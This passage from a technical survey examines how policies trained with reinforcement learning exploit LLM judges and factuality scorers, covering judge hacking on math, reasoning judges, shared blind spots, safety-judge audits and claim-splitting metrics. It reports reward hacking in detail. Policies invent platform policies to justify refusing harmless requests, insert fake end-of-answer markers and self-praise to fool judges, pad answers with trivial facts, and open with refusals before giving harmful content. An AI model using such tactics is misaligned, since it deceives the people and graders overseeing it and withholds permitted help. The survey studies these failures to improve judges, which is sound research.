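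A pattern also has to beat the policy's ordinary answers. Early in training the vulnerable judges accepted about 20 percent of all answers to hard problems and about 64 percent to easy ones. A pattern that they accept 61 percent of the time is far better than average on the hard problems, so GRPO makes it more common. On the easy problems it is slightly worse than average, and GRPO makes it rarer. (The hard and easy problems came from partly different sources, which may also have played a role.)

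Developers usually want to train on hard problems because a policy learns little from problems it already solves, but hard problems are also where the reward is easiest to exploit.

### When the wrong answers look right

Non-answers are easy to recognize, but many of the other errors that judges accept are not. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small policies on grade-school mathematics with judges that saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and used the known answers only to count errors. The judges wrote no reasoning, and the reward came from the probabilities they gave to "Yes" and "No".

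The policies learned to write fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly works out 5, 8 and 28 but adds them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepts the answer. In a sample of 220 accepted answers, the first mistake was in the plan of the solution in 127, in the arithmetic in 54, and in reading the problem in 28. A judge with a reference answer could have caught most of these by comparing the final numbers, which may be why the known exploits of such judges look much stranger.

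Wang asked what determines how deep this exploitation goes and how soon it starts. The table gives the results for a policy with half a billion parameters. Each judge's AUC is the chance that, before training, it scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The last column gives the number of steps until the share of wrong answers accepted rose 30 percent of the way from its starting value to 100 percent.

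| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted at the start (%) | Accepted in steps 101–150 (%) | Steps to 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45 | 99 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27 | 86 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16 | 47 | 49 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27 | 89 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28 | 76 | 23 |

Depth was generally lower with better judges. Across all 12 pairings of policy and judge, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69. Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but size alone was a poor predictor across families, as the last three rows show.

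In two comparisons that Wang had chosen in advance, the judge with the bigger lead over its policy failed sooner. For example, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over a policy three times as big, but it reached the 30 percent mark after 17 steps instead of 45. Twelve pairings are too few to establish whether a judge's quality or its lead better predicts how soon it fails. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, so the results also provide little evidence about judges that are weaker than the models they grade.

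Training on the judges' rewards did little to improve the policies' accuracy. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the small policy's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent, while the share that was correct fell from 33 to 25 percent. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy's accuracy rose by about 5 points, so the training method could improve that policy, but the smaller policy still showed no clear gain.

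### What an audit before training can find

Developers can test a judge on known kinds of non-answer before training starts, but they also need to sample answers from the policy to learn which of the judge's flaws matter. Lyu and colleagues found that 4,000 answers were enough, about 5 percent of the number in one of their training runs. If a pattern appeared in none of them, its exposure was almost certainly below 0.2, about a tenth of the lowest exposure that led to exploitation.

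The same judge can therefore be safe for one policy and unsafe for another, and its safety can change when the policy is fine-tuned on new data or as training proceeds. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the less exposed pattern later overtook the one that had led at first, so an audit that correctly predicts the first pattern may be wrong about the next. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can gain on it, so the false-positive rate matters more as exploitation advances.

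Blocking one pattern at a time barely delays exploitation. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, using a rule to block one pattern in each. In two runs they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, and it switched to another, which delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs.

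Whether training finds a wrong answer also depends on how many prompts it works on. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested this with a checker that accepted exactly one wrong answer for each of 64 prompts. The experiments varied how many prompts shared a wrong answer while keeping the false-positive rate fixed. Training amplified the wrong answers that worked on many prompts and suppressed those that worked on few. A punctuation mark that passes on most problems is about as widely shared as an error can be, whereas a checker's mistake about one formula may never spread.

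An audit can also miss some accepted errors entirely. So far, exposure has predicted exploitation only for a small policy on mathematics problems, with 14 known kinds of non-answer that the researchers had planted. A larger policy may find others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a way to steer training away from accepted errors that an audit has found, but its effect depends on how many of the accepted errors the audit covers. Wang's fluent mistakes would be especially hard to cover, since a program can detect a stray punctuation mark but needs the right answer to detect that 5 + 8 + 28 is not 31. Open-ended tasks may have no right answer to compare with.

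## Training on open-ended tasks against a reasoning judge

Most requests to a language model have no answer key, so researchers need another way to tell whether a policy is improving or only getting higher scores from its judge. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used a stronger judge for this. They compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges under the same conditions. Reasoning judges appeared clearly better, but reading the answers cast doubt on that result.

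### A reference judge and its imitators

The reference judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers to general requests from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues then trained smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score and nothing else. The reasoning judges first imitated the reference judge's written reasoning along with its scores, then practised with GRPO for the reward

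reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference judge's score)² / 81

A judge that gave a 7 where the reference judge gave a 9 received a reward of about 0.95, and one that gave no valid score received −1. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish properly, and the share of malformed outputs fell from 5–10 percent to less than 1 percent.

These judges then supplied the rewards for three policies, built from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours, on requests the judges hadn't seen. A reasoning judge needed as many machines as the policy did. During training, the training judge and the reference judge, which never supplied rewards, both scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

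With non-reasoning judges, the policies' rewards climbed, usually to the maximum of 9, while their scores from the reference judge eventually fell. This happened with every policy and judge size. A larger judge delayed the fall and let the reference score peak higher. Liu and colleagues also tried penalizing drift from the starting policy, at four strengths with the 14-billion-parameter judge, but this didn't prevent the fall.

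With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies also earned nearly the highest possible rewards, but this time the reference judge's scores rose too. They rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. (The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, did worse. Its policies declined by the end, though less severely than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.)

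### What the high-scoring answers contained

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers by the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that the sudden improvement came from a trick it used in all of them. It refused a harmless request, citing a platform policy. After a line that appeared to mark the end of its answer, it added a note praising the refusal and invented a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

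One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, claiming that the rules forbade essays, including 350-word ones, and advice on habits. In its reasoning, the reference judge treated these rules as real, concluded that the refusal was correct and found nothing adversarial. It gave the answer a 9.

That reasoning may well be faithful, since it gives the supposed ban as the reason for the score. It is also easy to refute, because the ban appears only in the answer being judged. Anyone who read either the reasoning or the answer would have caught the problem, but a chart of the two judges' scores showed a policy getting steadily better. This wasn't reward hacking by the experiment's own definition, because the reference judge's score was treated as the true value of an answer, and that score went up.

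Warning the judge didn't help much. It already had instructions to look for answers crafted to win a high score and to rate them very poorly, and special markers showed where the answer began and ended. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On its creative-writing questions, the Llama policy scored 89.6 percent, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 and just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4. On the harder technical questions, it scored only 39.1 percent. The two Qwen policies scored lower than the Llama policy, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. Both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b date from 2025, so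 newer judges may not overrate these answers.

### What made the difference

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why training against reasoning judges produced policies that the reference judge rated highly. The table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge, measured on 738 answers before policy training, and how the policies trained against it turned out. Agreement is given as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

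| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Fell by the end |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell by the end |
| 4B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 85.1 | Fell by the end |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Fell by the end |
| 8B, low reasoning effort | 79.9 | Fell more than with medium effort |
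| 8B, medium reasoning effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| 4B, high reasoning effort | 85.9 | Ended high |
| 8B, high reasoning effort | 89.3 | Ended high |

The judges trained by GRPO alone also wrote out their reasoning, but they weren't trained on the reference judge's reasoning. Policies trained against them ended up like those trained against non-reasoning judges, so writing out reasoning before scoring wasn't enough. Learning to reason as the reference judge did made the difference. When the judge was an untrained Qwen3-4B, which reasoned in its own way, the policies improved only slightly by the reference judge's scores.

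The reference judge wrote a rubric for each request. These rubrics raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but added only two points after the judge was trained. Policies trained against it still ended up reward hacking.

The smaller judges were trained to imitate examples of the reference judge's reasoning, and "reasoning effort" refers to how long the reasoning in those examples was. The low-, medium- and high-effort judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens per answer. Policies trained against judges that reasoned longer were better by the reference judge's standard.

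A last variation used pairwise judges with 8 billion parameters. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat, which made training take about six times as long. The reasoning judge picked the same winner as the reference judge 94.8 percent of the time, and the non-reasoning judge 90.0 percent. Training with the non-reasoning judge again ended in severe reward hacking. The policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8 percent on Arena-Hard's creative-writing questions and 86.2 percent on the hard ones, where o3 scored 86.8. The policy had also learned to deceive by scattering fake end-of-file markers through its answers, praising itself repeatedly, and restating the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's and mark the competing answer down for ignoring them.

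One explanation fits most of these results. A judge that copies only the reference judge's scores can match them on ordinary answers while relying on different cues, so a policy soon finds answers that it overrates and the reference judge doesn't. If the judge also copies the reasoning, it matches the reference judge more closely everywhere, including where the reference judge is wrong, so the two tend to overrate the same answers. If this explanation is right, the reasoning judges were no harder to exploit, but the exploits their policies found also worked on the reference judge.

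### Why the test set didn't predict this

In the table, training against judges with agreement scores of 87.8 and 89.3 had opposite results. Training against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge ended well, even though that judge had lower agreement than the non-reasoning judge more than three times its size. The test answers came from various other language models responding normally. Probably none of them invented a platform policy, so the test couldn't measure how a judge would respond to one.

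Other experiments have also found that more accurate judges are not always more useful. Lyu and colleagues planted non-answers in mathematics training. In their main runs, the judges' accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.379 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction). The more accurate judges were exploited more often, though this result comes from only four judges. Raychev and colleagues saved a story judge partway through its training, when its accuracy was 79.2 percent, and found that it trained a better policy than a later, more accurate version did.

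A less accurate judge can also be legitimately more useful if it gives fewer tied scores. Zhang and colleagues had judges apply written criteria using either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. Gpt-oss-20b was less accurate with ratings in all four settings, yet policies trained on its ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produced fewer ties, which gave GRPO more to learn from. However, gpt-oss-120b graded the policies, and it is a larger model from the same family as the judge, so the two may share some preferences.

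A judge's accuracy sometimes indicates how easily it will be fooled, since Wang's policies generally fooled the more accurate judges less. Wang's results may differ from Liu and colleagues' because the policies exploited different things. Wang's judges accepted ordinary mistakes, which an accuracy test contains, while Liu and colleagues' policies learned to write something that no ordinary answer resembles.

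### Blind spots that judges share

The training judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 all approved of the invented policies. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent verdicts would be, because the training judge learned from gpt-oss-120b, and gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from the same company.

A small calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose each of three judges accepts half of all wrong answers. If their errors are independent, all three accept a given wrong answer 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent of the time. Now suppose that half the wrong answers look plausible and each judge accepts 90 percent of those, but only 10 percent of the rest. Each judge still accepts half of all wrong answers, but the chance that all three accept one is now

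0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5 percent

Training makes this worse because it pushes the policy toward plausible wrong answers. If every wrong answer looked plausible, the panel would accept 73 percent of them.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect on grade-school mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged its own answers without an answer key and trained on the ones it preferred. The required answer format left little room for working, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20 percent. Zhou then showed the wrong answers from before and after training to judges that had not been used in the training.

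| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44 | 55 |

The model's errors became more convincing to the Llama and Gemma judges even though it never trained against them. Using the unanimous panel as the reward didn't solve the problem.

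Zhou found that a judge told to recompute the answer while checking it still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's cut that to 1.2 percent. A judge that works independently and requires an exact match can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake.

For the bicarbonate question, a judge could settle on its own answer, a first dose of 150 mEq, and then reject a response that gives 780. An essay has no final answer to match. Arena-Hard's instructions for its hard questions already tell the judge, GPT-4.1, to write its own answer before judging, yet the policy trained with a pairwise judge still scored 86.2 percent on those questions. GPT-4.1 could compare responses with its own answer, but it had no exact test that a deceptive response would fail.

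Judges can also share a tendency to reject good answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and an abstention 0.5. The judges had no answer key, and the researchers made them strict so that the models would learn to abstain.

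The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia or the Ottoman Empire, that a Llama model already answered correctly. One judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98 percent of the 187 other capitals of former states that it could name before, though it still named present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94 percent of the capitals it had refused to name. To confirm the cause, the researchers used a more lenient grader and set its verdicts on the twelve answers by hand. The trained model refused to name 5 percent of the unseen capitals of former states when they accepted all twelve answers, compared with 90 percent when they rejected all twelve.

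A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, also rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the models trained with it stopped giving 85 to 95 percent of the former capitals they had known. The models' overall accuracy and abstention rates looked much like those of models trained with random rejections, so the loss of a whole category was noticeable only by checking which questions the models refused.

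### Comparing the mathematics results

These findings seem to conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, whose policies exploited a reasoning judge but not a discriminative verifier. But the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Huang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's task | Match a final answer to a known one | Rate an answer to a general request |
| Reasoning judge | 1.5B; exploited | 4B and 8B; exploited, as reading one policy's answers showed |
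| Non-reasoning judge | 3B; held up | 1.7B to 14B; exploited |
| Yardstick | GPT-4o's grading and tests with known answers | gpt-oss-120b, which also taught the judges |

The results on reasoning judges agree more than they first appear to. The trained models exploited the judges in both experiments, but a punctuation mark doesn't match an answer key, whereas gpt-oss-120b accepted an invented policy. Judge size also matters, because Liu and colleagues' smallest reasoning judge was about as large as Huang and colleagues', and the models trained against it declined even by the reference judge's scores.

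The real disagreement is over non-reasoning judges, most likely because the tasks differ. A verifier that only has to decide whether two short answers match can learn to ignore the rest of the text, but a judge of overall quality has to respond to tone, structure and apparent helpfulness, all of which a policy can fake.

Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment is closer to Liu and colleagues', but its non-reasoning judges usually produced the better peak policy. In the one exception, the policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 1048, against 1013 for the one trained with a non-reasoning judge. Raychev and colleagues' reference judge wrote no reasoning for their reasoning judges to copy, and Liu and colleagues attribute reasoning judges' apparent advantage to such copying.

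Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that it isn't decisive whether a judge writes its critique before or after its verdict. Judges that gave the verdict first produced the best policies in 12 of 16 settings, mostly by small margins. But the researchers changed only the instructions and didn't train the judges, and gpt-oss-20b is built to reason before it answers, whatever order the instructions set.

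### Validating a judge before and during training

Tasks with known answers let researchers test remedies against correct answers that the policy can't influence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash policy on competition-style mathematics with a weaker, fixed judge. They hid the answer key from the judge and used it only to track the judge's accuracy. With the judge alone, rewards rose while the judge's verdicts and the policy's answers got worse.

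They then had the same policy also play a critic, which argued that each solution was wrong before the judge decided. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 without the critic. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer arguments, and the judge almost always sided with it because the judge favoured length. Training with the critic also used a learning rate four times lower, which may account for part of the delay in reward hacking. A critic might have pointed out to Liu and colleagues' judges that no platform policy existed, but this experiment tested critics only on mathematics.

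Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, propose a routine for checking safety judges, for which no answer key exists. Their main judge, a commercial model called Jev, outputs the probability that a response is harmful and writes no reasoning. The routine has four stages:

1. Fix the judge's question and a confidence threshold before training.
2. Test the judge on responses that people have labelled.
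3. Train a policy while two reference judges, which supply no reward, track how much harmful text the training judge confidently passes.
4. Have people label a sample of late responses.

In the second stage, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses. Another safety model, Llama-Guard-3, confidently passed 15 of those 30, compared with about 3 expected if the two models' errors were independent.

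The third stage revealed a problem that would not have shown up on a standard safety benchmark. When the researchers rounded Jev's probability to 0 or 1, the rate of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs, even though the success rate of attacks on the benchmark fell from 28.7 percent to about 16 percent. Using the unrounded probability as the reward reduced the rate of confidently passed harmful responses in all 11 runs, as measured by the main reference judge.

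Using two reference judges also helped. In runs with a different training judge, one reference judge flagged 310 responses from late in training, most of which opened with a refusal but then supplied the harmful content. The other reference judge labeled only 18 of the 310 unsafe.

Human annotators often disagreed with the reference judges. Among the responses that the main reference judge flagged as unsafe or controversial and Jev confidently passed, people found only 13.3 percent harmful. Across the full sample of 200, they found ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. But the two annotators also often disagreed with each other (Cohen's kappa was 0.21), and none of the ten responses was labeled harmful by both.

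## Splitting a long answer into claims that can be checked

The judges described so far each gave one verdict on a whole answer. A single verdict is a poor measure of factual accuracy, because a long answer usually mixes true and false statements. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write short biographies and found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence. In about 40 percent of sentences, Wikipedia supported only some of the pieces. They proposed splitting the text into single claims, checking each one, and reporting the share that passes.

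### From an answer to a score

One model-written biography in the paper is of Mary I of England. It includes the words "Her half-brother, Edward VI, succeeded their father in 1547". A typical pipeline would handle them in five steps:

1. A language model extracts short claims, such as "Edward VI was her half-brother" and "Edward VI succeeded their father in 1547".
2. It rewrites each claim to stand alone, so "their father" becomes "Henry VIII".
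3. A program looks up each claim in Wikipedia or a search engine and collects relevant passages.
4. A verifier, usually another language model, reads the claim with the passages and labels it supported or unsupported.
5. A program counts the labels and computes the supported share, which this field calls factual precision:

precision = supported claims / all claims

A model's FActScore is its average precision over the prompts it answers. Prompts that it declines don't count.

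Min and colleagues tested claim-by-claim checking by paying people about $4 per biography to check model-written biographies of 183 subjects against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5 percent of the claims in a biography from InstructGPT, 58.3 percent from ChatGPT and 71.5 percent from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. When two people labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88 to 96 percent of the claims.

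The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly meet the first two conditions. Equal weighting is riskier. If the bicarbonate answer made ten claims and only the dangerous dose was wrong, its precision would be 0.9. (*VetScore*, a 2026 method for veterinary answers, weights claims by risk instead.)

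SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) extended the approach beyond biographies in 2024. It searches the web, and it adds a step that rewrites vague references and a relevance check that drops claims not worth checking. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE's extractor still produced claims such as "3.2 is a number". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe one event or state in the world with the details needed to identify it, and skips opinions, advice and fiction. The extractor also receives the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace pronouns while extracting claims. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims in 334 of 360 judgements, but the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the trivial claims.

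Precision alone favours short answers, since a single safe claim scores 1.0. SAFE and VeriScore therefore combine it with a rough measure of completeness:

recall at K = supported claims / K, or 1 if that is smaller

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. It has no obvious right value, and the choice affects the score. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 on one benchmark with K at 64 but 66.4 with K at 178. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims made by the models under comparison, so a model's score depends partly on the other models in the comparison.

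### Padding the list

If a biography of Mary makes ten claims and two are false, its precision is 0.8. If the model then adds ten trivial truths, such as that Mary was a person and that she belonged to a royal family, precision rises to 18/20, or 0.9, although both errors remain and the reader learns nothing new. Padding raises F1@K even more. With K at 20, F1@K rises from 0.53 to 0.9, because recall rises from 0.4 to 0.9.

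Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, fine-tuned a small Mistral model to write bad biographies, which scored higher on FActScore than ordinary ones. Ordinary biographies scored 54.0 percent, compared with 83.0 percent for biographies full of obvious facts and 78.0 percent for biographies that kept repeating safe facts.

Their remedy is a filter, Core, that runs between extraction and verification. It gives each claim a weight:

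weight = −log(probability of the claim, given obvious facts about the subject)

A claim that is 99 percent likely given only that the subject is a person gets a weight of about 0.01, while one that is 5 percent likely gets about 3.0. Core then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim follows from another. With this filter, the obvious biographies scored 36.2 percent and the repetitive ones 21.9 percent, while ordinary biographies fell only to 49.6 percent. Core can still select informative facts about something other than the subject unless the developer adds a relevance check.

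### When wrong labels cancel out

A verifier can estimate the share of true claims correctly and still mislabel individual claims. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true, and the verifier rejects 5 percent of the true claims and accepts 20 percent of the false ones. It accepts 76 true claims and 4 false ones, so its score of 0.80 is exactly right even though eight labels are wrong.

The errors cancel only at this particular mix. If the true share is p, the verifier reports

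reported share = 0.95p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.20 + 0.75p

The verifier would report a true share of 0.575 for answers in which half the claims are true. Training can also change the error rates, because a policy may learn which false claims the verifier accepts. If the verifier came to accept 60 percent of false claims while the actual true share fell to 0.70, the reported share would rise to 0.845.

Min and colleagues found the same effect with two automatic verifiers. One combined a small Llama model with a second test based on word probabilities, and the other used ChatGPT. In the table, F1 measures how well each verifier identified the individual unsupported claims, and 100 is a perfect score.

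| Biographies by | Precision according to people (%) | Llama verifier: precision (%) | Llama verifier: F1 | ChatGPT verifier: precision (%) | ChatGPT verifier: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 41.1 | 83.2 | 47.6 | 87.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 58.7 | 70.5 | 65.1 | 80.2 |

The ChatGPT verifier judged single claims better but gave worse totals, because it mostly erred in one direction, by accepting unsupported claims. On PerplexityAI's biographies, a simpler Llama verifier came within 0.1 points of the human total with an F1 of only 51.1. Someone ranking models might reasonably choose the verifier with the better totals, but anyone who plans to read the labels, or reward a policy for single answers, needs the one that judges single claims better.

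### Where each stage goes wrong

Claim extraction is now fairly reliable. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 extracted claims by hand. One misstated the original text, 13 couldn't be understood on their own, and the extractor had missed only three claims. A similar check in *VetScore* (2026) found problems, mostly minor, in 11 of 120 passages. To catch claims that the extractor has invented or distorted, *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends discarding any that don't follow from the original text.

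Deciding how finely to split an answer is harder. *CREDENCE* (2026) points out that when evidence strongly supports two of the three assertions in a claim, a verifier may overlook that it contradicts the third. Splitting the claim more finely avoids this but can lose the connection between facts. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that a 1968 championship victory "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A search could confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing that the victory strengthened the reputation.

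Checking the claims against evidence causes more trouble. In a study by Song and colleagues, annotators compared 320 claims with search results and found 55 percent supported, 2.8 percent contradicted and the rest inconclusive. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so an "unsupported" claim is usually one that the search results neither supported nor contradicted. One example was the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. None of the search results mentioned that combination of details.

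The source used to check claims can also affect scores more than real differences between models do. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, scored the same biographies using web search and then using each subject's Wikipedia article. Switching to Wikipedia lowered precision by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers, and it changed their ranking.

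Splitting a claim helps little unless each sub-claim also gets its own search for evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that, on one dataset of rumours, splitting raised F1 by about 0.06 when each sub-claim had its own evidence, but hardly at all when the evidence for the whole claim was repeated for each sub-claim.

No stage catches omissions. The biography of Mary explains that her father's annulment put her out of the line of succession, but not how she returned to it and became queen. Every claim in it could be true, giving a precision of 1.0, and someone reviewing the list would find nothing to correct. (True claims can also mislead when read together, which is a separate problem.)

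### How the splitting method changes the verdict

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested whether splitting makes fact-checking more accurate. They split texts using three methods, combined the scores for the sub-claims into a verdict on the whole text, and compared that verdict with human labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50.

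| Texts | Verifier | Not split | Split by VeriScore | Split by Wice | Split by FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Single claims | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| Whole answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Whole answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

FActScore's method gave the best results with the weakest verifier and the worst with the other two. It split whole answers into 8.7 claims on average, compared with 5.1 for VeriScore. Its typical fault was splitting too finely, while VeriScore more often left out context. When the researchers had a model check the claims for such faults and revise them, FActScore's result with GPT-4o-mini rose from 57.9 to 67.0.

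Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model:

accuracy after splitting = accuracy on short claims × (1 − splitting errors) × (1 − evidence errors)

Short claims are easier to judge, but each extra claim requires another search and may distort the original answer. Suppose splitting introduces errors 10 percent of the time and raises evidence errors from 5 to 15 percent. If a weak verifier is 60 percent accurate on long texts and 85 percent accurate on short claims, splitting raises overall accuracy from 57 to 65 percent. If a strong verifier improves only from 85 to 90 percent, splitting lowers overall accuracy from 81 to 69 percent.

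The best number of sub-claims also depends on the text. In Hu and colleagues' tests, F1 for single sentences fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine sub-claims. For nine-sentence passages, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six sub-claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

Other studies also found that splitting helps capable verifiers little. In *MiniCheck* (2024), it barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but made checking two to four times as expensive. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), it made verdicts on numerical claims worse when the verifier already sampled several lines of reasoning. All of these tests used models much weaker than today's, which probably benefit even less from splitting. For a strong verifier, the main reason to split an answer may be to let people check the result.

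### How accurate the labels are

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares verification systems on FaStFact-Bench, which human annotators labeled. Macro-F1 in the table is the average of a system's F1 on supported claims and its F1 on unsupported claims. The number of searches is averaged over FaStFact-Bench and one other benchmark.

| System | Macro-F1 | False claims accepted (%) | Searches per answer |
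|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 62.1 | 65.6 | 106.9 |
| VeriScore | 60.9 | 50.3 | 19.2 |
| FActScore | 64.6 | 47.4 | 35.9 |
| VeriFastScore | 65.0 | 36.3 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.2 | 42.1 | None |
| EAVer | 74.1 | 35.9 | 3.1 |

VeriFastScore, a faster successor to VeriScore, extracts and labels all the claims together. EAVer, built from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, groups claims about the same person or thing, searches only when it is unsure of a claim in the group, and reuses what it finds. Claude Opus 4.8 beat all the older pipelines on macro-F1, even without access to search. But even EAVer accepted more than a third of the false claims.

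These figures should be read with some caution because the systems were graded on somewhat different claims. A claim counted only if its wording was close enough to one on the annotators' list, and the systems differed greatly in how many of their claims matched.

VeriScore did much better in Amatya and colleagues' own audit. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. VeriScore's labels matched their consensus on 84 percent of the claims, while the two researchers agreed with each other on only 78 percent. On the claims where the researchers agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of those it had accepted and 65 percent of those it had rejected. This implies that it accepted only a few percent of the unsupported claims, compared with half on FaStFact-Bench. Besides the different texts, one likely reason is that the audit, like VeriScore, counted a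 claim as unsupported when the evidence didn't settle it.

### What an auditor can check

Unlike a reasoning judge's verdict, the score here is a count of labels, so anyone can recompute it, replace a label they disagree with and see how much the score changes. Each label comes with a short claim and, usually, the passages the verifier read. A reader can check whether the passages support the claim without knowing how the verifier chose its label.

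Nobody can check every claim in a training run, but spot checks are informative. It is best to sample accepted and rejected claims separately. In Amatya and colleagues' audit, overall agreement was 84 percent, but that figure alone would not have shown that nearly all the errors were wrongful rejections. If an auditor checks 100 randomly chosen accepted claims and finds no mistakes, the error rate among accepted claims is probably below 3 percent. Checking accepted claims doesn't reveal omissions, so the auditor also has to read some complete answers.

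The auditor needs the claims and passages saved from the original run. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Some newer systems also save money in ways that leave less of a record. EAVer doesn't search when it is confident about every claim in a group, so those labels, including any confident mistakes, have no evidence attached.

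### Using the score as a reward

VeriScore originally took about two minutes to score an answer, too slow for reinforcement learning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and the reward

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

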